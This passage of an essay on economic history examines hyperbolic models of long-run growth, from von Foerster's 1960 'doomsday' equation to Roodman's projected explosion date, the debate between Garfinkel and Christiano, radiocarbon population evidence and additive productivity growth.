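Because x falls at a constant speed, it reaches zero in a finite time, and when x is zero, y is infinite. This is called a finite-time singularity. It arrives after 1 / (B × s × y₀^B) years, and since s × y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, this equals 1 / (B × the initial growth rate). An economy that grows exponentially, say at 3% a year, eventually passes any limit, but its output is finite on every date.

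The same steps give the doubling time. While output goes from y to 2y, x falls from y^(−B) to 2^(−B) × y^(−B). Dividing that fall by its speed, sB, gives

T = (1 − 2^(−B)) × y^(−B) / (sB).

Each doubling starts from twice the y of the one before, so T is 2^(−B) times as long. Doubling times halve if B = 1. If B = 0.55, close to the main estimate for world output, each doubling takes 0.683 times as long as the one before, or about a third less time.

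Output last doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. If that doubling lay on a curve with B = 0.55, the next doublings would be as follows.

| Doubling | Years taken | Ends in | Output (2019 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 19 | 2019 | 1 |
| Next | 13.0 | 2032 | 2 |
| Second | 8.9 | 2041 | 4 |
| Third | 6.1 | 2047 | 8 |
| Fourth | 4.1 | 2051 | 16 |
| Fifth | 2.8 | 2054 | 32 |
| All the rest | 6.1 in total | 2060 | infinite |

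There are infinitely many doublings, but their lengths form a geometric series with a finite sum. All the doublings after 2019 together take 13 / (1 − 0.683) years, or about 41.

### Infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026

The physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, applied this equation to population in *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (Science, November 1960). As Roodman recounts, they started by observing that exponential growth requires no contact between people, since two separate groups that each grow 1% a year also have a combined growth rate of 1%. But real people compete for resources and copy one another's inventions, and the number of such contacts depends on how many people there are. If the copying outweighs the competition, B is positive.

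They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. The curve implied doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Each is roughly half the time then left until November 2026, as expected when B = 1. Humans could never have reached a six-month doubling time, because pregnancy takes nine months.

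The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Newspapers and magazines around the world reported the date anyway, according to MacEachern (2026) in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. The paper warned that people's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

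13 November 2026 has passed, and the world population is a little over eight billion. The table compares actual population with a simplified version of the curve, which sets B to exactly 1, starts from the 1960 population and reaches infinity on that date.

| Year | Hyperbolic curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
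| 2000 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 27 | 7.6 |

The curve stayed fairly accurate for about three decades after publication. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the original equation began to lose accuracy around 1993.

Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the doomsday paper with von Foerster and describes the date as tongue-in-cheek. The doomsday paper's discussion section suggested that social, biological or ecological limits would act as a "people-stat", a kind of thermostat for population. Cohen objects that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation, which has no term for such a choice, but the discussion section did suggest that something would limit growth.

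### More people, more ideas

Kremer's 1993 paper explained why growth might depend on size, which a good fit alone doesn't do. More people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. The economist Simon Kuznets had argued in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. Discoveries can spread this way because sharing an idea, such as a plough design, doesn't leave anyone with less of it, as sharing a loaf of bread would.

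The equation follows from Kremer's formula for output, Y = A × p^α, where A is technology and p is population. When technology improves, population grows just enough to bring income per head back down to the subsistence level, which requires

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α).

With α at two thirds, population grows three times as fast as technology.

Now suppose that every person has the same small chance of finding an idea, and that each idea improves technology by the same percentage. Technology then grows at a rate c × p, where c is a constant, and

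growth rate of p = (c / (1 − α)) × p.

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Output is population multiplied by a constant income, so output follows the same equation.

The result doesn't depend on the generous assumption that ideas never get harder to find. Suppose technology grows at a rate c × p × A^(−θ), where a larger θ means that each advance makes the next one harder by more. Population is still tied to technology through food, so substituting as before gives B = 1 − θ(1 − α). With α again at two thirds, B is 1 − θ/3, and growth accelerates as long as θ is below 3. If θ is 1.35, each doubling of technology makes further progress about two and a half times as hard, and B is 0.55.

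Kremer estimated B from population data up to 1960 and got 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. On that estimate, each doubling of population takes 43% as long as the one before.

### How the demographic transition broke the loop

The last step in Kremer's mechanism, in which higher output leads to more people, stopped working in the twentieth century. Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies brought death rates down while birth rates stayed high, and world population growth reached 2.1% a year in 1968, fast enough to double the population in 33 years. Birth rates then fell, and the growth rate has since halved, which lengthens the doubling time to about 66 years. Women worldwide had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 by the late 2010s.

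Birth rates fall as incomes rise, a pattern demographers call the demographic transition. The economist Oded Galor attributes it mainly to technology, which raised the demand for skilled workers and so led parents to have fewer children and spend more on educating each one.

In the hyperbolic equation, the growth rate rises whenever population does, so the equation fails once richer people choose smaller families. Extra output now mostly raises income per head instead of adding people. Von Foerster's data ended just before this change became visible in world population, and there was no sign of it in the previous two thousand years of population figures.

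Output growth has slowed less than population growth. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman points out that poorer countries such as China have added to world growth by catching up with richer ones, though the room for catching up is limited.

### Putting output back into technology

Growth can also accelerate without a rising population if people invest output in research, education and machines. Roodman generalises Kremer's mechanism so that output feeds back into every input, including technology.

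An example in the Open Philanthropy essay shows how growth accelerates. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (people's skills) and technology, and produces one unit of output per generation. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, because it is like building a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology doubles output again, because everyone can use the better methods at once.

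Suppose each generation invests enough to increase every input by the economy's output at the start of that generation. In the first generation, each input goes from 1 to 2 and output rises to 2 × 2 = 4. In the second, each input gains 4 units and reaches 6, so output is 36. In the third, each input gains 36 units and reaches 42, so output is 1,764. Output has grown 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. If technology stays at 1 while the other inputs grow by the same rule, output goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

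Standard growth theory avoids the acceleration by assumption. Robert Solow once joked that it is one thing for a quantity to grow without limit and another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". In the model he published in the 1950s, technology and labour grow at fixed rates that the model does not explain, so the growth of output also settles down to a steady rate.

Roodman argues that steady growth needs explaining more than accelerating growth does. If output affects every input, growth is almost never constant, and the simulated economy either speeds up towards infinity or decays towards zero. Growth can still explode when each advance in technology makes the next one harder, because a growing economy has more to spend on research. The puzzle is why income per head in the United States has grown at a steady rate of about 1.7% a year since 1820. American population growth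 fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, which counts against the common explanation that steady population growth produced steady income growth.

This is a gap in the theory of steady growth, but growth has still been steady over the last two centuries, the best-measured part of the record.

### Roodman's fit to twelve thousand years

Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to world output from 10,000 BC, when it was about $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The paper is dated June 2020, and Roodman posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. The data start in 10,000 BC because earlier figures are especially speculative and growth before the evolution of language may have worked differently. Roodman used one observation per decade after 1950, so that short-term fluctuations would not distort the long-term estimate, and gave the oldest figures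 about a third of the weight of modern ones.

The model is stochastic, meaning that chance plays a part in it. Over each instant, output changes by

dY = (s × Y^(1 + B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1 + B)) dW.

The first term is the hyperbolic equation. The second allows for steady losses, such as forgotten skills, when δ is negative. In the third, dW is a random shock and σ sets its typical size. A shock such as a plague or an early invention changes output immediately and, through the first term, all later growth. Running the equation many times from the same starting point gives a range of alternative histories. In one of Roodman's runs, growth explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000.

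Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. To check the method, Roodman simulated thousands of histories with a known B and estimated B from each. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, which is a close fit for such a simple model. Roodman also rejects a single exponential for the whole period, but this doesn't rule out Hanson's model, in which the exponential rate changes several times.

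Starting from output in 2019, the model gives a probability of about 10^−69 that growth never explodes. The median date of the explosion is 2047, with a standard error of eight years.

In this model, output that never explodes must eventually shrink towards zero. It would first have to fall to about $69 million a year, the level below which losses outweigh growth. Output in 2019 was roughly a million times higher, so the probability of 10^−69 is the chance of a collapse on that scale from shocks of the kind seen in the past. It doesn't measure how likely growth is to settle at 3% a year, because the equation doesn't allow that outcome.

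The date also depends on which observations go into the fit.

| Data used | B | Median explosion date | Chance of no explosion from the first date |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BC, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |
| From 1 million BC, one per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
| From 10,000 BC, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
| From 10,000 BC, one per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | about 1 in 6 billion |

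The right-hand column starts each simulation at the beginning of the series instead of in 2019. In the first row, almost every simulated history from a million BC ends in decay, so civilisation looks very unlikely under the model. Roodman suggests that either only the rare successful histories contain anyone to write about them, or the model leaves out too much. The second explanation seems more likely. In a Malthusian economy, a fall in population raises income per head, which helps the population recover, and a model with output as its only variable can't capture that.

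Large errors in the ancient figures shift the projected date by only a few years. When Roodman reduced every observation in proportion to its uncertainty, cutting the oldest by nearly two thirds, the date moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising them all in the same way moved it to 2043.

### Why 2047 instead of 2060

The doubling-time calculation used almost the same B but gave a different date, 2060, because it started from a different growth rate. The time until infinity is 1 / (B × current growth rate), so a higher starting rate brings the date closer. The table uses B = 0.55 and instantaneous growth rates, which are slightly lower than annual ones.

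| Growth rate in 2019 | Basis | Years to infinity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | Roodman's fitted constants at the 2019 level of output | 25 | 2044 |
| 4.4% | A hyperbolic curve whose last doubling took 19 years | 41 | 2060 |
| 3.5% | Average actual growth, 2010–2019 | 52 | 2071 |

Random shocks in Roodman's model delay the first date by about three years, to 2047. The fitted constants describe the average relationship between the economy's size and its growth over twelve thousand years. By that relationship, the world economy should have been growing at about 7% a year in 2019, but it was growing at about half that rate. The 2047 date therefore depends on growth returning to the long-run curve at once, while the 2060 date is based on a starting point closer to the actual growth rate.

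In another of Roodman's checks, the same method applied to data ending in 2000 gives a median date of 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data, when growth was slow, makes the median 16 years later, 2047. With De Long's series, also ending in 2000, the median date is 2022, which has already passed.

### Where the model fits badly

To see whether the Industrial Revolution was part of the long-run trend, Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Output in 1820 was $741 billion, higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He did the same for 1870 and 1913, each time fitting the model to all the earlier data, and actual output was again above the 90th percentile.

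If the model were right, these percentiles would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one date to the next. One result at the 95th percentile would not mean much, but three high ones in a row suggest that growth in the nineteenth century departed from the earlier pattern. Since 1960, growth has instead been slower than earlier history would imply, and the shortfall has widened with each decade. A formal test confirms that the errors are not independent.

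These errors count against the model's main attraction, that it needs no separate explanation for the Industrial Revolution. On a chart that spaces dates by their distance from 2047, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from a straight line. But the simulations are a stricter test, and there the industrial deviation is larger than chance would normally produce.

The model does even worse with other measures. Fitted to world population, it gives a B of 0.56, about half of Kremer's estimates, and a median explosion date of 2175. For income per head, which barely changed for millennia and then took off, the typical simulated history explodes before 6000 BC. Roodman considers the model less suitable for income per head because people invest total output, not an average.

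### Reading an impossible prediction

Output cannot become infinite, so something in the model must fail before 2047 or any similar date. Roodman accepts that history may stop following the old pattern, perhaps because technology can only advance so far. But Roodman prefers to treat the infinity as a sign that the equation is leaving the range in which it works, and that a factor once safely left out of it has begun to matter. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette made the same argument in 2001, describing singularities as indications of an approaching change of regime.

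The equation treats innovation as a continuous stream of tiny steps that spread instantly, but real inventions take time to develop and adopt. This simplification may be harmless when growth is 1% a year, but not when it is 1% an hour. With delay included, output no longer becomes infinite, though it could still become enormous. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for that to happen, since machines that could plan and invent would do what a growing population once did.

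The equation also assumes that people keep investing the same share of output however their circumstances change, and it leaves out the limited supply of energy and natural resources. Roodman added resources to a simulated economy, where they renewed slowly and production used them up. Growth accelerated as before, but the boom then exhausted the resources and output collapsed to zero. Roodman hopes that this is unrealistic, partly because people would react to the shortage. The simulation shows that a model can reproduce thousands of years of accelerating growth without predicting infinite output.

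Roodman concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that output may one day shoot up, collapse, or do one and then the other. This claim is easier to defend than a prediction of a particular date, but much harder to test. Either a boom or a collapse would confirm it, and a long stretch of steady growth wouldn't refute it, because that stretch could turn out to be a pause.

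## Whether the record shows steps, acceleration or a single change

Roodman's long-run curve and Hanson's growth modes both describe economic growth speeding up, but they differ on when it did. A third hypothesis is that growth stayed slow and irregular for thousands of years and then rose once, over the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

| Hypothesis | When farming began | From early farming to 1500 | After 1500 |
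|---|---|---|---|
| Several steady modes | Growth jumps to a new steady rate | Growth stays steady | Growth moves to a third, much faster steady rate |
| Continuous acceleration | Growth rises with the size of the economy | Growth keeps rising | Growth rises further along the same curve |
| A single change | No lasting rise needed | Growth is slow, with no upward trend | Growth rises once |

All three accounts predict that growth rose after 1500, so data from the best-measured centuries do little to distinguish them. Ben Garfinkel, who researches the governance of AI, points out in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that fitting one equation to the whole record doesn't help either. Suppose an economy did not grow before 1700 and then grew 2% a year. Fitting the hyperbolic equation to that history would still give a B above zero, even though the growth rate changed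 only once. Deciding between the accounts therefore requires evidence from before the Industrial Revolution.

Steady and hyperbolic growth would have produced similar world output between 1000 BC and AD 1000. In De Long's series, output rises from $23.55 billion to $131 billion over that period. Steady growth between those figures would give $55.5 billion in year 1, while hyperbolic growth would give $45.7 billion with Roodman's B of 0.55, or $39.9 billion with a B of 1. Steady growth and Roodman's curve differ by a factor of 1.2 in that year, less than the factor of 1.5 between De Long's and Maddison's estimates. De Long's estimate, $68.65 billion, is higher than all three predictions.

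### Testing the population estimates

Garfinkel set out to test Kremer's claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the first farmers to the twentieth century. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Garfinkel nevertheless fitted the hyperbolic equation to these population figures, starting in 10,000 BC and adding later dates one at a time. The estimate of B is not significantly above zero until about 1750, though it is significantly below one. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Giving longer intervals more weight makes B significantly positive for most end dates, but mostly because of one data point, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Without that point, B is again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the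 Industrial Revolution. Between 5000 BC and the last couple of centuries before industrialisation, an exponential curve fits better than a hyperbolic one with B set to 1.

Garfinkel concludes that a single change fits the record at least as well as a long-standing hyperbolic trend, and that the data are too poor to support a much stronger conclusion.

Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post that the important question is whether B is above zero, not whether it equals one. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. The interval of −0.2 to 0.5 excludes one, which counts against Kremer's original claim, but it includes both zero, at which growth never explodes, and values such as 0.4, at which it still does.

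Roodman also objected that nobody in the debate had clearly defined a good fit. Any curve fits any data (Roodman's example is the Manhattan skyline) if the gaps between them count as noise. A model becomes testable only when it includes a rule for the noise, usually that each error is independent of the others. If a curve levels off in 1950 while population keeps climbing, every later error falls on the same side, so the errors aren't independent and the model fails. Kremer's was the only earlier work Roodman found that met this standard. Hanson's fit had an average error of 1.7% but no such test, while Roodman's own model included one and failed it.

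Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks regressions on growth rates make the analysis too sensitive to noise, and prefers to compare periods far apart. Suppose population rose fivefold between year 1 and 1700. At the same growth rate, it would have risen about 13,000-fold (5^(10,000/1,700)) over the previous ten thousand years. Roodman's series implies about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, and published estimates for year 1 range from 170 million to 400 million. On these figures, population rose only 40- to 100-fold over that period, so growth must have sped up.

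That conclusion depends heavily on the population estimate for year 1. If the usual figure is too low and population only doubled between year 1 and 1500, a constant growth rate would imply a rise of 2^(10,000/1,500), or about 100-fold, over the preceding 10,000 years. This is within the range of the estimates, so there would be no acceleration to explain. Christiano accepts that the figures for these centuries are probably too noisy to use, but he thinks this removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration and doesn't affect the other reasons for believing in it.

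### Britain, China and the choice of a starting assumption

With such weak data, much depends on which hypothesis seemed more likely beforehand. Christiano favors the hyperbolic model partly because it is simpler. A model with three exponentials has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Its prior probability is also spread over many possible growth rates and dates, so each combination gets less. Christiano adds that three exponentials fit the period since 1500 badly, and that this is the only period for which Garfinkel considers the data at all reliable.

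The argument works well against Hanson's model, which specifies its growth rates. It is weaker against the alternative to hyperbolic growth that Garfinkel finds most likely, in which each earlier era was messy and hard to describe, with a rough limit on how fast the economy could grow. That hypothesis makes few precise predictions, so it is difficult to refute, and data that matched it would not support it much.

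Garfinkel is sympathetic to the idea of a single change mainly because most economic historians describe the Industrial Revolution as a break with the past. In Robert Allen's account, for example, expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and England had unusually cheap coal to run them. Mechanisation then made further research profitable, and growth began to sustain itself. Before the Industrial Revolution, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, so the supply of fertile land limited how much energy each person could use.

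Kremer's theory has trouble explaining why the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain rather than China. If more people produce more ideas, China should have had an advantage, because it had something like 30 times Britain's population and a similar level of development. Yet historians usually credit China with negligible technological progress in the same period. Garfinkel also cites North and South Korea, whose growth rates differed by perhaps a factor of ten for much of their history. Their institutions differed far more than their populations did, so barriers other than population size can hold growth down for decades.

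Roodman answered that "technology" in economic models covers institutions and culture as well as machines. More people may mean more societies trying different arrangements, and others can copy the ones that work. Christiano attributes Europe's lead to chance. He considers a gap of 500 years ordinary random variation over twelve thousand years, and thinks there was a good chance that China would have been innovating and growing rapidly again within 500 years.

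The two also disagree about whether China's growth was already speeding up. Christiano cites figures showing that its population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800. Garfinkel attributes this largely to wider trade and to American crops, such as potatoes and maize, which grew on land unsuitable for rice or wheat. He quotes one set of estimates in which Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 while income per head fell by about a quarter. Population growth of this kind is weak evidence of faster invention, and American crops could arrive only once. Their arrival also complicates Christiano's appeal to the years after 1500, since they raised population in Europe too.

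Garfinkel lists many differences between industrial and farming economies, including energy, transport, schooling, finance and organised research. Christiano replies that a long list makes a sudden change less likely, because separate causes would have to shift at the same time. Garfinkel thinks the changes may have caused one another, and that they seem to have happened together whether or not anyone can explain why.

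The distinction between steps and smooth growth looks partly like a matter of scale in the economic historian Anton Howes's account. Each new technology raises output once, with diminishing returns as it reaches its last users. Total growth looks exponential when many technologies arrive close together, and the economy appears to stagnate when they arrive far apart.

### Whether farming sped up growth

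Archaeologists can estimate prehistoric population growth from radiocarbon dates instead of relying on old guesses. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other datable material, so the number of dates from each century gives a rough index of how many people lived then. Researchers convert each measurement into a range of probable calendar years, add the ranges together, and correct for the greater chance that older material has decayed or washed away. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the resulting curve is the population's growth rate.

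Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the foraging population there grew 0.041% (± 0.003%) a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at the same long-term rate, and estimates for Australia and for North America as a whole were similar. Without the correction for lost material, the Wyoming and Colorado rate is 0.053%, which is higher but still slow.

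This result is a problem for both of the more elaborate hypotheses. In Hanson's model, farmers doubled their output about 250 times as fast as hunters, but here the two grow equally fast. Growth of 0.041% a year for 7,000 years makes a population about 18 times as large, so under continuous acceleration with a B of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen almost fivefold. Instead, the curve looks exponential over the whole period, with swings lasting a few centuries around a steady trend.

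The foragers in this study were also growing far faster than the hunters in Hanson's model, who took 224,000 years to double. They lived after the last ice age, when the climate was warmer and more stable. Zahid and colleagues suggest that the global climate, or something in human biology, regulated long-term growth everywhere. If so, the jump in growth that Hanson attributes to farming may have come partly from the end of the ice age.

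To check the method, they compared its result with HYDE's estimates of world population, which do not use radiocarbon and imply growth of 0.043% a year between 12,000 and 2,000 years ago. The agreement offers limited reassurance, because HYDE's compilers give their figures an error of 100%, and the estimates are the same kind of rough figures that Garfinkel distrusts.

Such slow growth also requires births and deaths to stay almost exactly in balance. Using survival rates from modern foragers, Zahid and colleagues calculate that 4.11 births per woman produce growth of 0.04% a year. Raising this to 4.15 births, a 1% increase, doubles the growth rate. No population could stay so close to balance for thousands of years by chance, so something must have pushed it back whenever it grew too fast, as would happen in a Malthusian economy.

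### What radiocarbon dates miss

Forager populations that anthropologists have observed directly grew much faster. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen 2020) lists rates of 1.4% to 2% a year for four such groups and 0.26% for a fifth. At 1% a year, a hundred people would become a billion in about 1,600 years, so no group can have sustained such growth for long.

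Tax records suggest that between the 1550s and the mid-eighteenth century, the numbers of Sámi hunters in northern Norway and Finland repeatedly grew by 1% to 3% a year and then collapsed, sometimes because of war and sometimes after complaints that game had run out. Tallavaara and Jørgensen then simulated a population that rises and falls in this way every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 radiocarbon dates from it, and built the usual curve. The curve showed roughly the average trend, but none of the booms and crashes.

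That average is the relevant quantity for theories of long-run growth, so the measured 0.04% remains useful, but its cause is disputed. In Kremer's theory, foraging populations grew because they accumulated ideas. Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that the average size of a foraging population depends on how much food the environment provides and can't keep growing unless that supply grows too. If so, a warmer, wetter world could have produced the same curve.

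Christiano raised a different doubt, that radiocarbon dates may be unreliable as a guide to population just when a society changes how it lives and what it makes. Farmers build larger settlements and leave different rubbish, so a rise in dated material at the start of farming may not match the rise in population. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one in three chance that these series are useless for choosing between the hypotheses.

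Other studies do find that growth rose when farming arrived. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, found faster growth after farming was introduced in both radiocarbon data and cemetery data, where a higher share of young skeletons indicates a higher birth rate. The two measures were correlated. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* dates a considerable shift in growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu to about a century after the earliest rice farming there.

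*Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes a consistent pattern in which the population of most regions boomed after the first farmers arrived, then declined within a few hundred years. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* draws on 5,263 dates from the central Mediterranean, where population began to rise about 8,100 years ago, peaked around 7,500 years ago and then fell for a thousand years.

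These booms are compatible with the steady long-term rate. Suppose a region's population doubles in the 500 years after farming arrives, growing 0.14% a year, and then stays level for 1,200 years. Over the whole 1,700 years, its growth averages 0.04% a year, the same as that of the foragers in Wyoming. In that case, farming raised the number of people the land could support without permanently raising the growth rate. A Malthusian economy would show this pattern after any large improvement in food production, but Hanson's theory requires a permanent rise in the growth rate.

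*Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* takes a position between steps and smooth acceleration. It finds waves of faster growth over much of the past 12,000 years, probably driven by population and technology reinforcing each other. Kremer proposed the same mechanism, but in his model growth accelerates smoothly. The paper interprets industrial growth as another such wave, with fossil fuels added.

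### When English growth began

The industrial transition left much better records, and most of them are British. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, used them to estimate total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour don't account for. The usual formula is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α),

where K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP.

Records of capital and working hours do not go back to 1600, so Philippon estimated productivity, A, from income per head. In standard growth theory, investment keeps the capital stock in step with productivity, and output per worker ends up proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income. Raising income per head to the power 1 − α, which is two thirds when α is one third, therefore gives a stand-in for A. The method assumes that hours worked per person and capital's share of income did not change,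 which Philippon calls heroic assumptions.

With productivity in 1890 set to 1, the British level stays at about 0.4 until around 1650. It then rises by 0.0014 a year to roughly 0.7 in 1830, and by 0.0058 a year from then until the First World War. Growth thus began more than a century before the classic Industrial Revolution, and the annual increase became about four times as large in absolute terms around 1830.

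The early start may be partly an illusion, because cottage industry spread through the countryside after 1650, and if people were working longer hours, income per head would have risen without any gain in productivity. However, Philippon notes that a seventeenth-century increase agrees with separate estimates of English productivity from 1250 to 1870 by the economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson.

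A change that unfolds in stages over at least two centuries doesn't fit the idea of a sudden break. It does fit Garfinkel's version of the single change, a transition lasting a few hundred years, but the slower the transition, the harder it is to distinguish from continuous acceleration. Statistical tests don't help much, because straight-line and exponential forecasts of productivity are nearly the same when growth is this slow. Philippon finds that they perform about equally well for many countries before 1914. He also located the breaks using the full series, whereas someone forecasting in 1830 would not have noticed the change until about 1850.

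### Productivity that adds instead of multiplying

Hanson's third mode assumes that the industrial economy has its own steady growth rate, and most economic theory treats productivity in the same way. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested this against an alternative. In the exponential model, productivity rises each year by a constant percentage of its current level. In the additive model, it rises each year by a constant amount:

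A(next year) = A(this year) + b.

The test compared exponential and additive models of productivity using American data from 1890 to 2022, excluding 1942 to 1946. The percentage growth in the exponential model and the amount added in the additive model could both drift over time. Each model forecast productivity ten years ahead and was scored on the probability it assigned to the actual result. The exponential model started with a 90% prior probability, which barely changed until the 1970s. From about 1980, almost all the probability was on the additive model, apart from a dip in the 2000s. The additive model's mean squared forecast error was less than half that of the exponential model.

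The pattern also appears outside the United States. On ten-year forecasts, the additive model had smaller errors in 22 of 23 countries. Productivity in Taiwan and South Korea also rose in nearly straight lines during decades often described as miraculous. China's record is ambiguous, with a break around 1980 and some acceleration after 2000.

When a quantity grows by the same amount each year, its percentage growth rate falls. The table combines the British and American estimates, with productivity in each country set to 1 in 1890.

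| Period | Level at start | Added each year | Growth rate at start | Growth rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1650–1830 | 0.4 | 0.0014 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| Britain, 1830–1914 | 0.7 | 0.0058 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| United States, 1890–1933 | 1 | 0.017 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| United States, 1933–2019 | 1.75 | 0.057 | 3.3% | 0.9% |

In every period, the growth rate starts high and falls until a break raises the yearly addition. Philippon links the American break around 1930, which neither model could have predicted, to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine several decades after their invention.

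Output per hour grows faster than productivity (A) because better technology also makes more capital worth having. With α at 0.3, output per hour is proportional to A^1.43, so it curves upwards even when A follows a straight line, though its growth rate still falls. Counting from 1947, when the yearly addition to productivity was 2.45% of that year's level, the additive model implies the following doublings of output per hour.

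| Doubling | Years taken | Ends in |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 1972 |
| Second | 41 | 2014 |
| Third | 67 | 2081 |

Under additive growth, each doubling takes 1.62 times as long as the one before, whereas on Roodman's curve each takes about two thirds as long. An industrial economy growing additively so has no characteristic doubling time, and Hanson's figures of 15 years or 6.3 years would describe only a particular stretch of data. World output also depends on population and on poorer countries catching up, so its doubling time need not follow the table. But the slowdown since the 1970s is in the direction that additive growth predicts.

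Slowing growth between breaks can be consistent with the steady 1.7% growth of American income per head since 1820, which Roodman found puzzling, if new breaks arrive often enough to offset the slowing. In Philippon's model, productivity rises in a straight line but has a 0.5% to 1% chance each year of moving to a new line, with a slope proportional to the level of productivity at that point. Breaks would come every one or two centuries on average. The model resembles Hanson's sequence of modes, except that percentage growth slows within each one and three of the breaks have occurred since 1650.

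Additive growth is better supported as a description of the recent past than as a general law. Jones and colleagues say they can reject strongly exponential growth but not milder upward curvature. The result also depends on what counts as productivity. Philippon's straight line for the United States since 1947 includes gains from better education, and without those gains productivity growth is slower than linear.

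The two models differ most in how much one invention helps the next. Philippon asks what would have happened if the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. On the exponential model, output today would be about twice as high, because every later advance would have multiplied the early gain. On the additive model it would be about 15% higher, which Philippon finds far more believable.

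Additive progress is still compatible with Kremer's mechanism in the distant past. In the version of Kremer's model in which ideas get harder to find, a θ of 1 means that a fixed number of people add a fixed amount to technology each year. If labour's exponent is two thirds, B is also two thirds, so growth still accelerates. Garfinkel notes the same result. Additive growth since 1930 is therefore evidence against a steady industrial mode, but only weak evidence about whether farming economies were accelerating.

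### How slow growth before 1500 must have been

Under every revision of the figures, average growth before 1500 was well below 0.5% a year, compared with around 3% today. If world output had grown by even 0.5% a year from year 1 until about 1585, when De Long's series reaches $275 billion, it would have multiplied about 2,700-fold, so output in year 1 would have been about $100 million. At $400 a head, that would support about 250,000 people worldwide, but published estimates are 170 million or more. Errors in the population figures could not plausibly explain a gap of several hundredfold.

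The path between the two is much less certain. Garfinkel is confident that growth was far higher between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, but he regards the exact shape of the curve as unknown. He recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Christiano concludes from the historical record only that "maybe, maybe not" an acceleration is coming, which he considers a large change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

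Rejecting the smooth curve doesn't make another acceleration unlikely. Roodman came to accept that growth may well have sped up in episodes that may all be over, but he pointed out that Hanson's episodic model also implies an explosion. If a new mode doubled output every few days or weeks, the next one could follow within days and double it in seconds. Garfinkel agrees that someone who is convinced of the episodic view and has seen growth jump twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. The radiocarbon evidence casts doubt on whether farming was one of those two jumps.

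## What makes a mode of production new

A new way of producing and faster growth can each occur without the other, though comparisons between AI and earlier revolutions usually assume that the first brings the second. A society can change its tools, main inputs and property rules without growing faster. If the radiocarbon dates are right, farming transformed how people got their food while the population kept growing at its old long-term rate. An economy can also grow very fast by adopting methods other countries already use.

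### Marx's modes and Hanson's

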